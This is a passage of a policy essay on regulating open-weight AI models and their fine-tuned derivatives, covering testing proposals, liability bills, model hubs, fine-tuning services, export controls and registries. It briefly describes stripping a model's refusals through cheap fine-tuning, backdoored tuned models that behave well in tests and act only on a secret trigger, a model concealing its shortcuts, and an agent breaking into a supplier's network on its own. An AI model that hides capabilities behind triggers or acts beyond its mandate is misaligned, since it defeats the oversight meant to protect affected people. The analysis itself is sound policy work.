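Other open-weight developers published much less in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released Llama 4 with no public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs. The researchers found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That same month, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated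 R1 with few constraints, although R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that general benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison shows that developers follow different rules, not that R1 was more dangerous.

Governments have started to do some of this testing. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An outside assessment can replace the developer's own worst-case test only if the assessors get the weights early enough to train the model further and somebody can still stop the release.

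### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wants mandatory testing before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

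Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models, but that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, since the people likely to attempt a biological attack are not legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposed instead testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He said that testing should settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus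 that would take years to defend against, even in the best case.

This is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement about facts, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is what test score should bar a developer from publishing. A single limit for open and closed models would be too lenient on open ones or too strict on closed ones, because a closed provider can respond to misuse after launch. Applying the limit to the model after worst-case fine-tuning would account for that difference.

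People who support mandatory testing have criticized Anthropic's later lobbying. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and arguably made it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic responded by saying it would revise part of the draft.

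### Tiered release

A developer has more choices than publishing the weights or keeping them entirely private. Özcan and colleagues propose that the degree of openness should depend on how safe the developer has shown the model to be:

| Model | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| Low risk under a credible standard, as most models may be | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a safety threshold but of clear scientific benefit | Approved researchers can download the weights |
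| Too risky to hand over, but useful to study | Researchers work with the model in a controlled environment, without the weights |
| Too dangerous for any of these | Most of the world has no access |

The idea of approved downloads comes from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to vetted researchers. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might also have to present a safety case, a structured argument with precise claims about the model and evidence for each.

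Approved downloads are the weakest part of this plan. Once a researcher holds the weights, the developer depends on that person's honesty and computer security, and Llama leaked under a similar arrangement. Medical databases face the same problem, but a leaked database can't help a stranger carry out new tasks. The controlled environment is safer because the weights never leave the developer's machines, but it rules out some of the research people want open weights for.

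Thresholds will be difficult to agree on as well. Özcan and colleagues compare a US National Academies report and a RAND Corporation report on AI and biological weapons. Both concluded that the AI systems of the time could not create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. RAND nevertheless treated the danger as much more urgent, partly because it concentrated on general-purpose language models while the National Academies studied specialised design tools. Regulators who relied on different reports could easily set different thresholds.

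### California's SB 1047

The best-known attempt to write this responsibility into law is SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to assess such a model before releasing it, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

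These duties also covered derivative models, so the original developer had to take reasonable care that versions fine-tuned by other people did not pose such a risk. A fine-tuned version counted as a new model, with the modifier as its developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for a version whose refusals someone else had removed with a few dollars of computing.

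Under the standard of reasonable care, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested for tampering and used the best available safeguards. It did not have to guarantee that every derivative would be harmless. The standard was still demanding for open-weight models, because no safeguard in the weights withstands enough fine-tuning. A developer with a sufficiently dangerous model might have found that the only reasonable precaution was to keep the weights private.

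Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that three later state bills moved away from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including liability for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state legislation up to June 2026, concludes that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

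### Strict liability for derivatives

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute proposed the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states with a stricter liability rule than SB 1047's. It would make developers liable without proof of fault, a rule courts already apply to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Victims who sue for negligence have to show that the developer was careless, and the Institute considers this impossible when outsiders cannot see the relevant decisions made inside a laboratory.

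The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, if the model can cause catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that releases weights is liable for all such harm that is reasonably foreseeable and occurs within five years of the release, whether the original model or one derived from it causes the harm.

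Suppose a company releases a model of this kind in January 2027, and in 2030 a stranger fine-tunes a copy and uses it to shut down a state's power grid. The company must pay if the attack was reasonably foreseeable, even if it tested the model carefully, trained it to refuse such requests and prohibited such use in the licence. Under SB 1047, those precautions could have been a defence.

The same attack in 2033 would fall outside the five years, but the company might still be liable under the bill's general rule. That rule makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. It applies to every frontier developer in the "chain of development", including the developer of a base model that someone later fine-tuned. A court would probably apply the narrower clause on open weights instead, since its limits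 would otherwise be pointless, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

Someone who modifies a released model for a harmful purpose would owe nothing under this bill unless they were also a frontier developer. Deployers, hosts, universities and smaller modifiers are exempt, though other laws still apply to them. The bill lets frontier developers in the chain recover part of the cost from each other, but not from an exempt modifier. Victims gain a defendant they can find and who can probably pay. The drawback is that the bill does nothing more to deter the exempt modifier who chose the harmful purpose.

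Liability could discourage worst-case tests like OpenAI's, because the results could provide written evidence that a particular harm was foreseeable. Skipping the test would not be a good defence, because liability depends on what the developer could reasonably have foreseen, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against running it. Making the test compulsory by law would solve this problem. The threshold also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 3 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but neither company has passed that figure alone. The bill would probably hold neither of them liable unless they are affiliated or a court adds the runs together.

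The argument about evidence is also weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones. A victim's experts can download the model, fine-tune it themselves and see what it does. Strict liability would still make a lawsuit easier, because the experts can't see what the developer knew before release, but the burden on victims is not as heavy as the Institute suggests.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Including operators matters for open-weight models because someone who downloads a model and runs it as an agent would be an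 operator.

### The three federal bills

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What happens before release |
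|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs a licence for the model |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

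A power to block an open-weight model is useful mainly before its weights are published. MONITOR's timing would suit these models well, because the developer needs approval first. The SAFE AI Act requires testing before a model is deployed internally or externally, which would be early enough if publishing the weights counts as deployment. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, much longer than open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

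The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, addresses fine-tuned versions most clearly. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later substantial modification. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained such a model or begun to. In the example of the two companies, if the second company's training counted as a substantial modification, the combined 1.1 × 10^26 operations would make the finished model a frontier model, and the second company would probably be its developer. Counting both rounds of training closes the gap in the Future of Life Institute's bill and resembles the cumulative test that the European Commission dropped from its rule on modifiers.

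The definition works less well for a model that has already passed 10^26. Every fine-tuned version would pass too, so much depends on which modifications are substantial and whether the person who makes one has "trained" the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft from the same sponsors left the Commerce Department to decide which modifications are substantial. That draft also required frontier developers to publish a report before deploying a substantially modified model, but it did not count anyone with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. Most people who modify open-weight models would therefore have had no duties under it.

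The July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, required developers to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. Open-weight developers could point to large benefits, such as research and private use. Many of these benefits come from people who modify the model, so a fair comparison would also have to include the risks from derivative models.

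The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

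Critics say this would make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. As Hashim and colleagues describe the rule, that depends on whether a fine-tuned copy is still the original developer's model and on whose intention counts. If someone fine-tunes a model to attack hospitals and it does, that person intended the attack, so the original developer might escape liability. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its own documents and the model then breaks into a supplier's network by itself, nobody intended the break-in, and the original developer would be a more natural defendant. The rule would then hold the developer more responsible for accidents than for deliberate misuse, although most critics of open weights worry more about misuse.

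### Whether it is fair to blame developers for strangers

Developers object that they can't supervise strangers who use their models. The law does not usually hold a toolmaker liable for a burglary committed with its tools, and a criminal's deliberate act often breaks the legal link between a product and the harm.

Supporters of liability reply that developers choose to publish weights knowing how easily others can remove the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's bill also excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause of the harm. This reply is strongest when the model gave the attacker something unavailable elsewhere. If several similar models were already free to download, the attacker would probably have used one of those, and holding one developer liable for the whole loss looks arbitrary. Courts could use the comparison in OpenAI's test to judge what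 the model added, but then no developer would be liable for small increases that add up over time.

### Whether liability would end open release

A developer earns little directly from weights it gives away, so even a small chance of a billion-dollar judgment could outweigh the benefit of publishing. Insurance might not help, since the Institute itself describes these harms as too large for an insurer to absorb. Closed developers would also face strict liability, and on paper a broader form of it. But they can reduce their exposure by monitoring customers and correcting faults, so in practice the rule would favour closed models.

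Supporters can point out that most models would be unaffected. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example took less than a hundredth of the threshold. The developers above it are mostly large companies, and liability applies only after a catastrophe. But the objection is strong for the most capable open-weight models, which are also the ones that worry supporters of liability. If the worst case is unlikely, a testing requirement would harm open release less than liability would, because a developer that passed could publish without setting money aside for lawsuits.

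### Free speech

Requiring a license to publish model weights may also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway.

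The argument that weights are speech draws on court decisions about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning fits weights less well, because almost nobody can learn anything by reading them. Weights also lack a human author, which makes copyright in them doubtful and weakens the free speech claim.

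A government can still regulate protected code because of what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted the program's function, not its ideas. A government could defend a limit on dangerous weights in the same way.

If courts treated weights as speech, the procedure for blocking a release would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go promptly to a judge. A licensing system like MONITOR's would be the most exposed to challenge. Anthropic's draft would probably be safer because the government would have to persuade a court, a requirement the draft's critics dislike. Liability after a catastrophe avoids prior restraint, although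 a developer could still argue that the threat of ruinous damages discourages lawful publication.

### Foreign developers

Many of the most popular open-weight models come from China. The Future of Life Institute's bill would formally cover their developers, since it applies whenever the harm occurs in the state or someone there can use the model. But a victim could win in court and still collect nothing from a company with no American assets. If only American developers had to test their models or accept liability, users might switch to foreign models that pose the same risk.

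Anthropic accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. In the meantime, he would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale. These measures might slow the training of models beyond the reach of American law, but they would not affect weights already published. American authorities have more influence over the companies that store published models and run them for American customers.

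## The case for acting through hosts and registries

Most people who modify or use a published model rely on someone else's servers at some point. They download it from a hub, pay a service to tune it, or send requests to a company that runs it. These companies have offices and bank accounts, so a regulator can find them even when it can't find thousands of individual modifiers. Their terms of service also let them turn customers away.

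Users of the largest models are particularly dependent on hosts. At half a byte per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so hardly anyone could run it at home, let alone train it. Smaller models are easier to run privately, but people still have to get them from somewhere. Hugging Face hosts millions of models, according to its *Hub documentation*. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that just two sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, hosted thousands of models modified to produce deepfakes. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, calls such hubs gatekeepers and compares them to app stores.

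Hosts differ in how much they can observe:

| Host | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The files, their description and the uploader's account | Restrict or remove the model |
| Fine-tuning service | The training data, the grader and the tuned model | Refuse the job or withhold the result |
| Inference provider, which runs models for customers | Requests and answers | Filter them or close the account |
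| Cloud provider, which rents out machines | Who rents them, and how many | Check customers or end the contract |

The blog post *Responsibility follows control* argues for layered rules, each aimed at whoever controls a particular decision. On that principle, a host should be responsible for what its own service does, and whoever modified the model should be responsible for the rest.

### Model hubs

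A developer can make people ask for access before they download a model, and Hugging Face calls such a model gated. The check can be very light. When an organisation gates a whole collection of models, Hugging Face by default approves any user who agrees to share contact details, so the developer gets a list of names without having assessed anyone. Some developers review requests by hand instead. A Stanford laboratory asks applicants for its medical models to show that they have valid ethics training, according to a forum post, *Gated Models*. Approved users can still pass the weights on to others.

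Hubs also have content rules. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the company's terms, quotes a requirement that users take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking for it to be made private, gating it, or disabling access. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* forbids projects that are designed for, or encourage, the creation of sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its maker markets it. Someone who removed a model's refusals in general and advertised no forbidden use could fairly argue that GitHub's rule did not apply.

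Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Under Hugging Face's *Moderation* instructions, reporting a model opens a public discussion on its page. This warns other users, but it could also alert people who want to misuse the model.

AI Forensics' July 2026 audit, *Unmoderated by Design*, found a wide gap between policy and practice on Hugging Face. It examined Spaces, which are applications that run on the site and let visitors use a model in a browser. Senator Margaret Hassan cited the findings in a letter to Hugging Face released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces would undress a clothed woman in response to a six-word prompt. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked prompts or uploaded images. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces without advertising them for sexual use, and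 73% of the requests they received were sexual.

The letter says that Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a gap in safeguards among some developers of these tools, but also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform is not technically possible. That is a weaker excuse for the handful of image editors at the top of its own rankings, though it may be true of a site with so many different applications. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face* guide, the company already has a partner firm scan models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. Testing whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests takes more computing than scanning a file, because someone has to run the model. A hub could reduce the computing needed by testing only models that reach a certain number of downloads.

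### The Australian standard

Australia has turned some of these voluntary practices into law. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, defines a model distribution platform as an online service whose purposes include making models available and that lets users upload them. The standard applies to foreign services only so far as they serve people in Australia.

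The platform's terms must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that any model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone has broken this term, it must enforce the term. If it learns that anyone has used one of its models to make such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model. In court, the platform has to produce evidence of what it did to enforce its terms.

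The uploader's duty is closer to a training-time constraint than most laws on modifiers. Someone who tunes an image model and wants to share it on a hub must consider one specific harm before uploading, however little computing power the tuning took. After eSafety raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders, not only Australians, so one regulator altered the conditions for modifiers everywhere by dealing with a single company. The maximum penalty for breaking a standard is A$49.5 million.

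The standard is narrow, though. It covers certain illegal and extreme content but not, for example, a model that has learned to conceal its shortcuts. Most of the platform's duties also start only when it becomes aware of a problem. During consultation, the regulator dropped broader requirements for hubs on safety staffing, development programmes and assessments of design features, after feedback that some obligations were disproportionate and infeasible (eSafety, *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard*, 2024).

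Some companies are also unsure whether they are hubs. In 2025 emails that the regulator eSafety (2026) released, GitHub argued that it was not a model distribution platform because it blocks ordinary files above 100 MiB and most models are far larger. It added that it could not detect misuse of models it does not run. eSafety replied that a service counts as a distribution platform even if distributing models is only one of its purposes, and that GitHub lets users upload models in several files or through its large-file feature. eSafety also cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that researchers had linked to child abuse material. It believed the model was still available on GitHub in substantially the same form.

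### Fine-tuning services

A company that tunes models for customers can intervene earlier than a hub, before the modified model exists. Microsoft automatically checks customers' training data for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. If the harmful content exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. If the job succeeds, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful responses before making it available, which can catch accidental damage from harmless data.

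Neither check is reliable against a careful adversary. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a harmful dataset may look completely harmless, and that the tuned model may behave well in tests and reveal its dangerous abilities only when given a trigger the adversary knows. The service can still monitor the model in use if the customer has to run it on the service. If the customer can download the tuned weights, the tests before release are the service's last chance to act.

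Screening can also reject legitimate work. In *Fine tuning problems*, a list of threads on OpenAI's user forum, one person asks why a training file was rejected after it had passed the company's public moderation tool. Such complaints don't show how often this happens, but a hospital tuning a model on notes about self-harm could easily trigger a false alarm. Services could reduce the harm to legitimate users by explaining rejections and offering human review.

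Fine-tuning services are especially well placed to constrain the training process. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which the customer uploads prompts and writes a grader that gives each response a numerical reward, and the platform runs the training. Because such a service controls what the grader receives, it could send only the final answer, so that no customer could directly reward or penalise the model's written reasoning. A company that fine-tuned Kimi K3 for others could do the same without guessing what the customer intended or inspecting the finished weights.

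Every customer's training run would then follow Google's rule. Researchers who study the effects of such penalties would need an exception. The rule would not affect someone who rented bare machines and ran the training themselves.

### Cloud and inference providers

An inference provider can put filters around an open-weight model, just as the developer of a closed model can. It can also ban certain uses in its terms and hold customers responsible. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes many restrictions on open models, but it describes firms that provide access to models as "often best positioned" in its advice to policymakers on misuse and security.

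Cloud providers that rent out machines usually know less about how customers use them. Reading a customer's training data would breach the privacy that many businesses pay for, so checks tend to cover who the customer is and how much computing they use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Such checks could reveal a company that was extensively retraining a frontier model, but almost nothing about someone removing a model's refusals, because that job is small and looks like thousands of others.

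The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists customer checks as a useful measure because they let a developer grant access selectively. But hosts often lack the information a regulator wants, as the American government found in June 2026 when it tried to restrict two of Anthropic's closed models by nationality.

### Export controls after publication

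Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. The weights themselves are a poor target because people abroad already have them, but a country can still control services that run, tune or store the model within its borders.

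Earlier American controls mostly did not restrict open weights. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not control open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, adds that the rule exempted a model built on published weights if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Almost every fine-tuned model would qualify. A speaker on the policy podcast ChinaTalk said that the Trump administration is not enforcing those controls.

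The June 2026 order restricted access instead. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one in the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, the department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that a transaction now needs a licence. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

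In that episode, acting through a service let the government quickly obtain safeguards from a company it could name, but millions of legitimate users lost access in the meantime. The legal basis was also uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that traditional controls assume an item moves between countries, but customers of a hosted model get access to its abilities while the weights stay on American servers.

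If courts accepted this use of export law, the government could try it on an American company that runs Kimi K3 for foreign customers. Those customers could switch to a host elsewhere or download the model themselves, options that Anthropic's customers did not have. The control would therefore have the most effect on very large models, which few machines can run. Applying it to downloads would do more damage. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users, which would destroy the core of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

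### What a registry would add

A host can act only on the models it stores or runs. A registry of derivative models would connect the records of many hosts, so that investigators who found a problem with one model could trace the models derived from it.

Hugging Face already has a simple, voluntary way to record which models a new model was derived from. Its *Model Cards* documentation explains that someone who uploads a derivative model can name its parent in a field called `base_model`, or list all the parents if the model merges several. The site then determines whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter (such as a set of LoRA matrices), a merge, or a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Visitors can follow the links to find other models with the same parent. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* provides a similar display on another hub.

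But the record depends on the uploader's cooperation. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that model cards are not required. If an uploader lists the wrong parent model or none at all, the error may go unnoticed unless someone tests the weights. The field also doesn't record which behaviour the modifier rewarded or whether the safeguards survived.

A registry intended for safety would need more than this. A useful entry for a tuned version of Kimi K3 might contain:

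| Entry | Why a regulator would want it |
|---|---|
| Parent model and exact version | To find every model affected by a flaw in the parent |
| Name and contact details of the modifier | To send warnings and ask questions |
| Type of training, source of the data, and what the grader read and rewarded | To identify risky objectives, including penalties on written reasoning |
| Safety results before and after the change | To see whether the tuning damaged the safeguards |
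| Where people can download or use the model | To ask hosts to restrict it |

Suppose researchers discover that a widely used model helps attackers when given a certain phrase, and that the fault survives fine-tuning. Without a registry, the developer can warn the public and hope that people who have modified the model notice. A regulator with a registry could contact the maker of every registered model derived from the original, ask hosts to suspend the most dangerous versions, and later check which versions their makers had repaired. The regulator would not have to ban any kind of training in advance.

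Policy proposals differ on who should file with a registry. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models, which would mainly apply to the companies that train them. Williams and colleagues would also register some modifiers of regulated models. Alternatively, the host could file automatically whenever someone published a derivative model, and the modifier would add details only if the model became popular or its safety results got worse. The third option seems the most workable because the host already has much of the information and there are far fewer hosts than modifiers.

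### China's filing system

China has a register with legal force, although it covers services rather than weights. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. If a provider breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

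A company that builds on another firm's model may have an easier route than full filing. Under a January 2025 notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, registration with a local office is for applications that directly call a model already on file, through an API or by other means. The application must display the model's name and filing number. According to the notice, 302 generative AI services had been filed by the end of 2024, and 105 applications or features were registered during that year.

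A shopping site that sends customers' questions to an unchanged, filed model is using that model directly. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers the result to the public would probably need to file in its own right, because the original assessment did not cover the modified model. Unlike the EU's rule on modifiers, this requirement does not depend on how much computing power the fine-tuning took.

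| Record | Who files | What triggers filing | If nobody files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's parent field | Uploader | Nothing, since it is voluntary | The link is missing |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | Modifier of a regulated model | A significant change to safeguards, or another reason to expect unacceptable risk | Penalties set by the legislature |
| China's filing and registration | Provider of the service | Offering a covered service to the public | The authorities can suspend the service |

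The Chinese system does not cover everything an AI safety registry would need to. The measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so someone who modifies a model privately has nothing to file. Publishing weights for foreigners to retrain is also different from running a service in China. The measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so the filing serves political censorship as well as safety. Another country could adopt the procedure with different tests, but it would have to prevent officials from using the register to suppress lawful speech.

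### Private copies and other hubs

People can avoid every host by keeping a model on their own machines or sharing it directly. A LoRA file is small enough to send in a message. Models removed from one hub may also reappear on another. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organised an effort to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that these users uploaded the copies to Hugging Face.

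The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can still slow the spread of published weights. The Civitai case gives this some support, since the archivists chose another large public hub over private file sharing, which suggests that people value a site where others can find their models. If the main hubs shared lists of removed files and recognised altered copies, re-uploading would be harder. The institute thinks the main barrier to using such identification tools is integrating them into the hubs' systems.

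Host rules would deter casual users much more than a capable group planning an attack, because such a group needs only one copy and has no reason to publish its own version. They are therefore better suited to common harms such as deepfakes than to rare catastrophic ones.

### Research models and inconsistent decisions

Researchers sometimes need models without safeguards, such as to test a new defence or measure the most harm a released model could do. A hub that removed all such models would make this work harder, and a company worried about fines might remove too many. Hubs can also be inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden.

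Gating is a reasonable compromise. A hub could keep the model available to researchers who identify themselves and explain their purpose, as the Stanford laboratory does with its medical models. But gating excludes anonymous researchers and can disadvantage people without a university address, so a hub should reserve it for models with a specific, serious danger. Giving reasons for removals and allowing independent appeals would help with inconsistent decisions. Hugging Face's policy already allows complaints to the company and to a certified dispute settlement body.

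### The burden on hobbyists

Many derivative models are experiments that almost nobody downloads. If every one needed a safety report, hobbyists would stop sharing their work or move it to sites that keep no records, which would leave the registry less complete. Even a short form becomes tiresome for someone who uploads ten versions in an evening.

Automatic filing removes most of the work of registering a model. The tuning program can record the parent model, the hub can add the date and account, and a fuller report can wait until the model passes a download threshold or enters a commercial product. Hobbyists would lose some privacy, though a registry could limit this by keeping their contact details confidential. A download threshold would miss dangerous models that few people download, so the hub would still need to act on credible reports about them.

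## The case for leaving modification free

Many companies and researchers who build on open models think nobody should have a say over what other people train a released model to do, whether through licences, laws, hosts or registries. In their view, fine-tuning is something people do to a file on their own computers, and it hurts no one until somebody uses the result for fraud, hacking or harassment. They add that laws against those acts already apply whichever model the culprit used, and that rules on training would burden thousands of firms, hobbyists and laboratories with ordinary purposes, while the few people with criminal purposes would ignore them. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters see the developer's loss of control, which critics complain about, as the strength of open weights, because no single company can control who uses a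 model or how.

### The restrictions behind the July letter

The best-known defence of open weights is a letter dated 24 July 2026, written while American officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models. Parts of the Trump administration had tried this before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025:

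| Measure | Who considered it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Commerce Department | Cut off American access without a licence |
| A security advisory | National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Discourage American companies from using the models |
| An executive order on hosting | White House | Let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
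| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Target Chinese open models |

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four options. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and the idea came up again. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, adds two more options, sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Officials also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by training on its outputs (distillation).

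These measures concerned where a model came from, not what people trained it to do. But a company that can't obtain or host K3 can't retrain it either, so the measures could still greatly limit people who modify models.

### What the signatories argued

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first appeared with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The longer list published by Microsoft includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

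The signatories make four main claims. The first is that open weights increase competition, because many organisations can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. This creates rivalry among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among the companies that train models.

They also argue that open weights let customers control their data and models without depending on one provider. The June order that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide made this argument more persuasive. The Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 a day later and, according to The Next Web, cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

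Their third claim is that researchers anywhere can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Research on durable safeguards supports this. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama model, and Jin and colleagues used a Qwen model. Neither group could have done this work without access to the weights.

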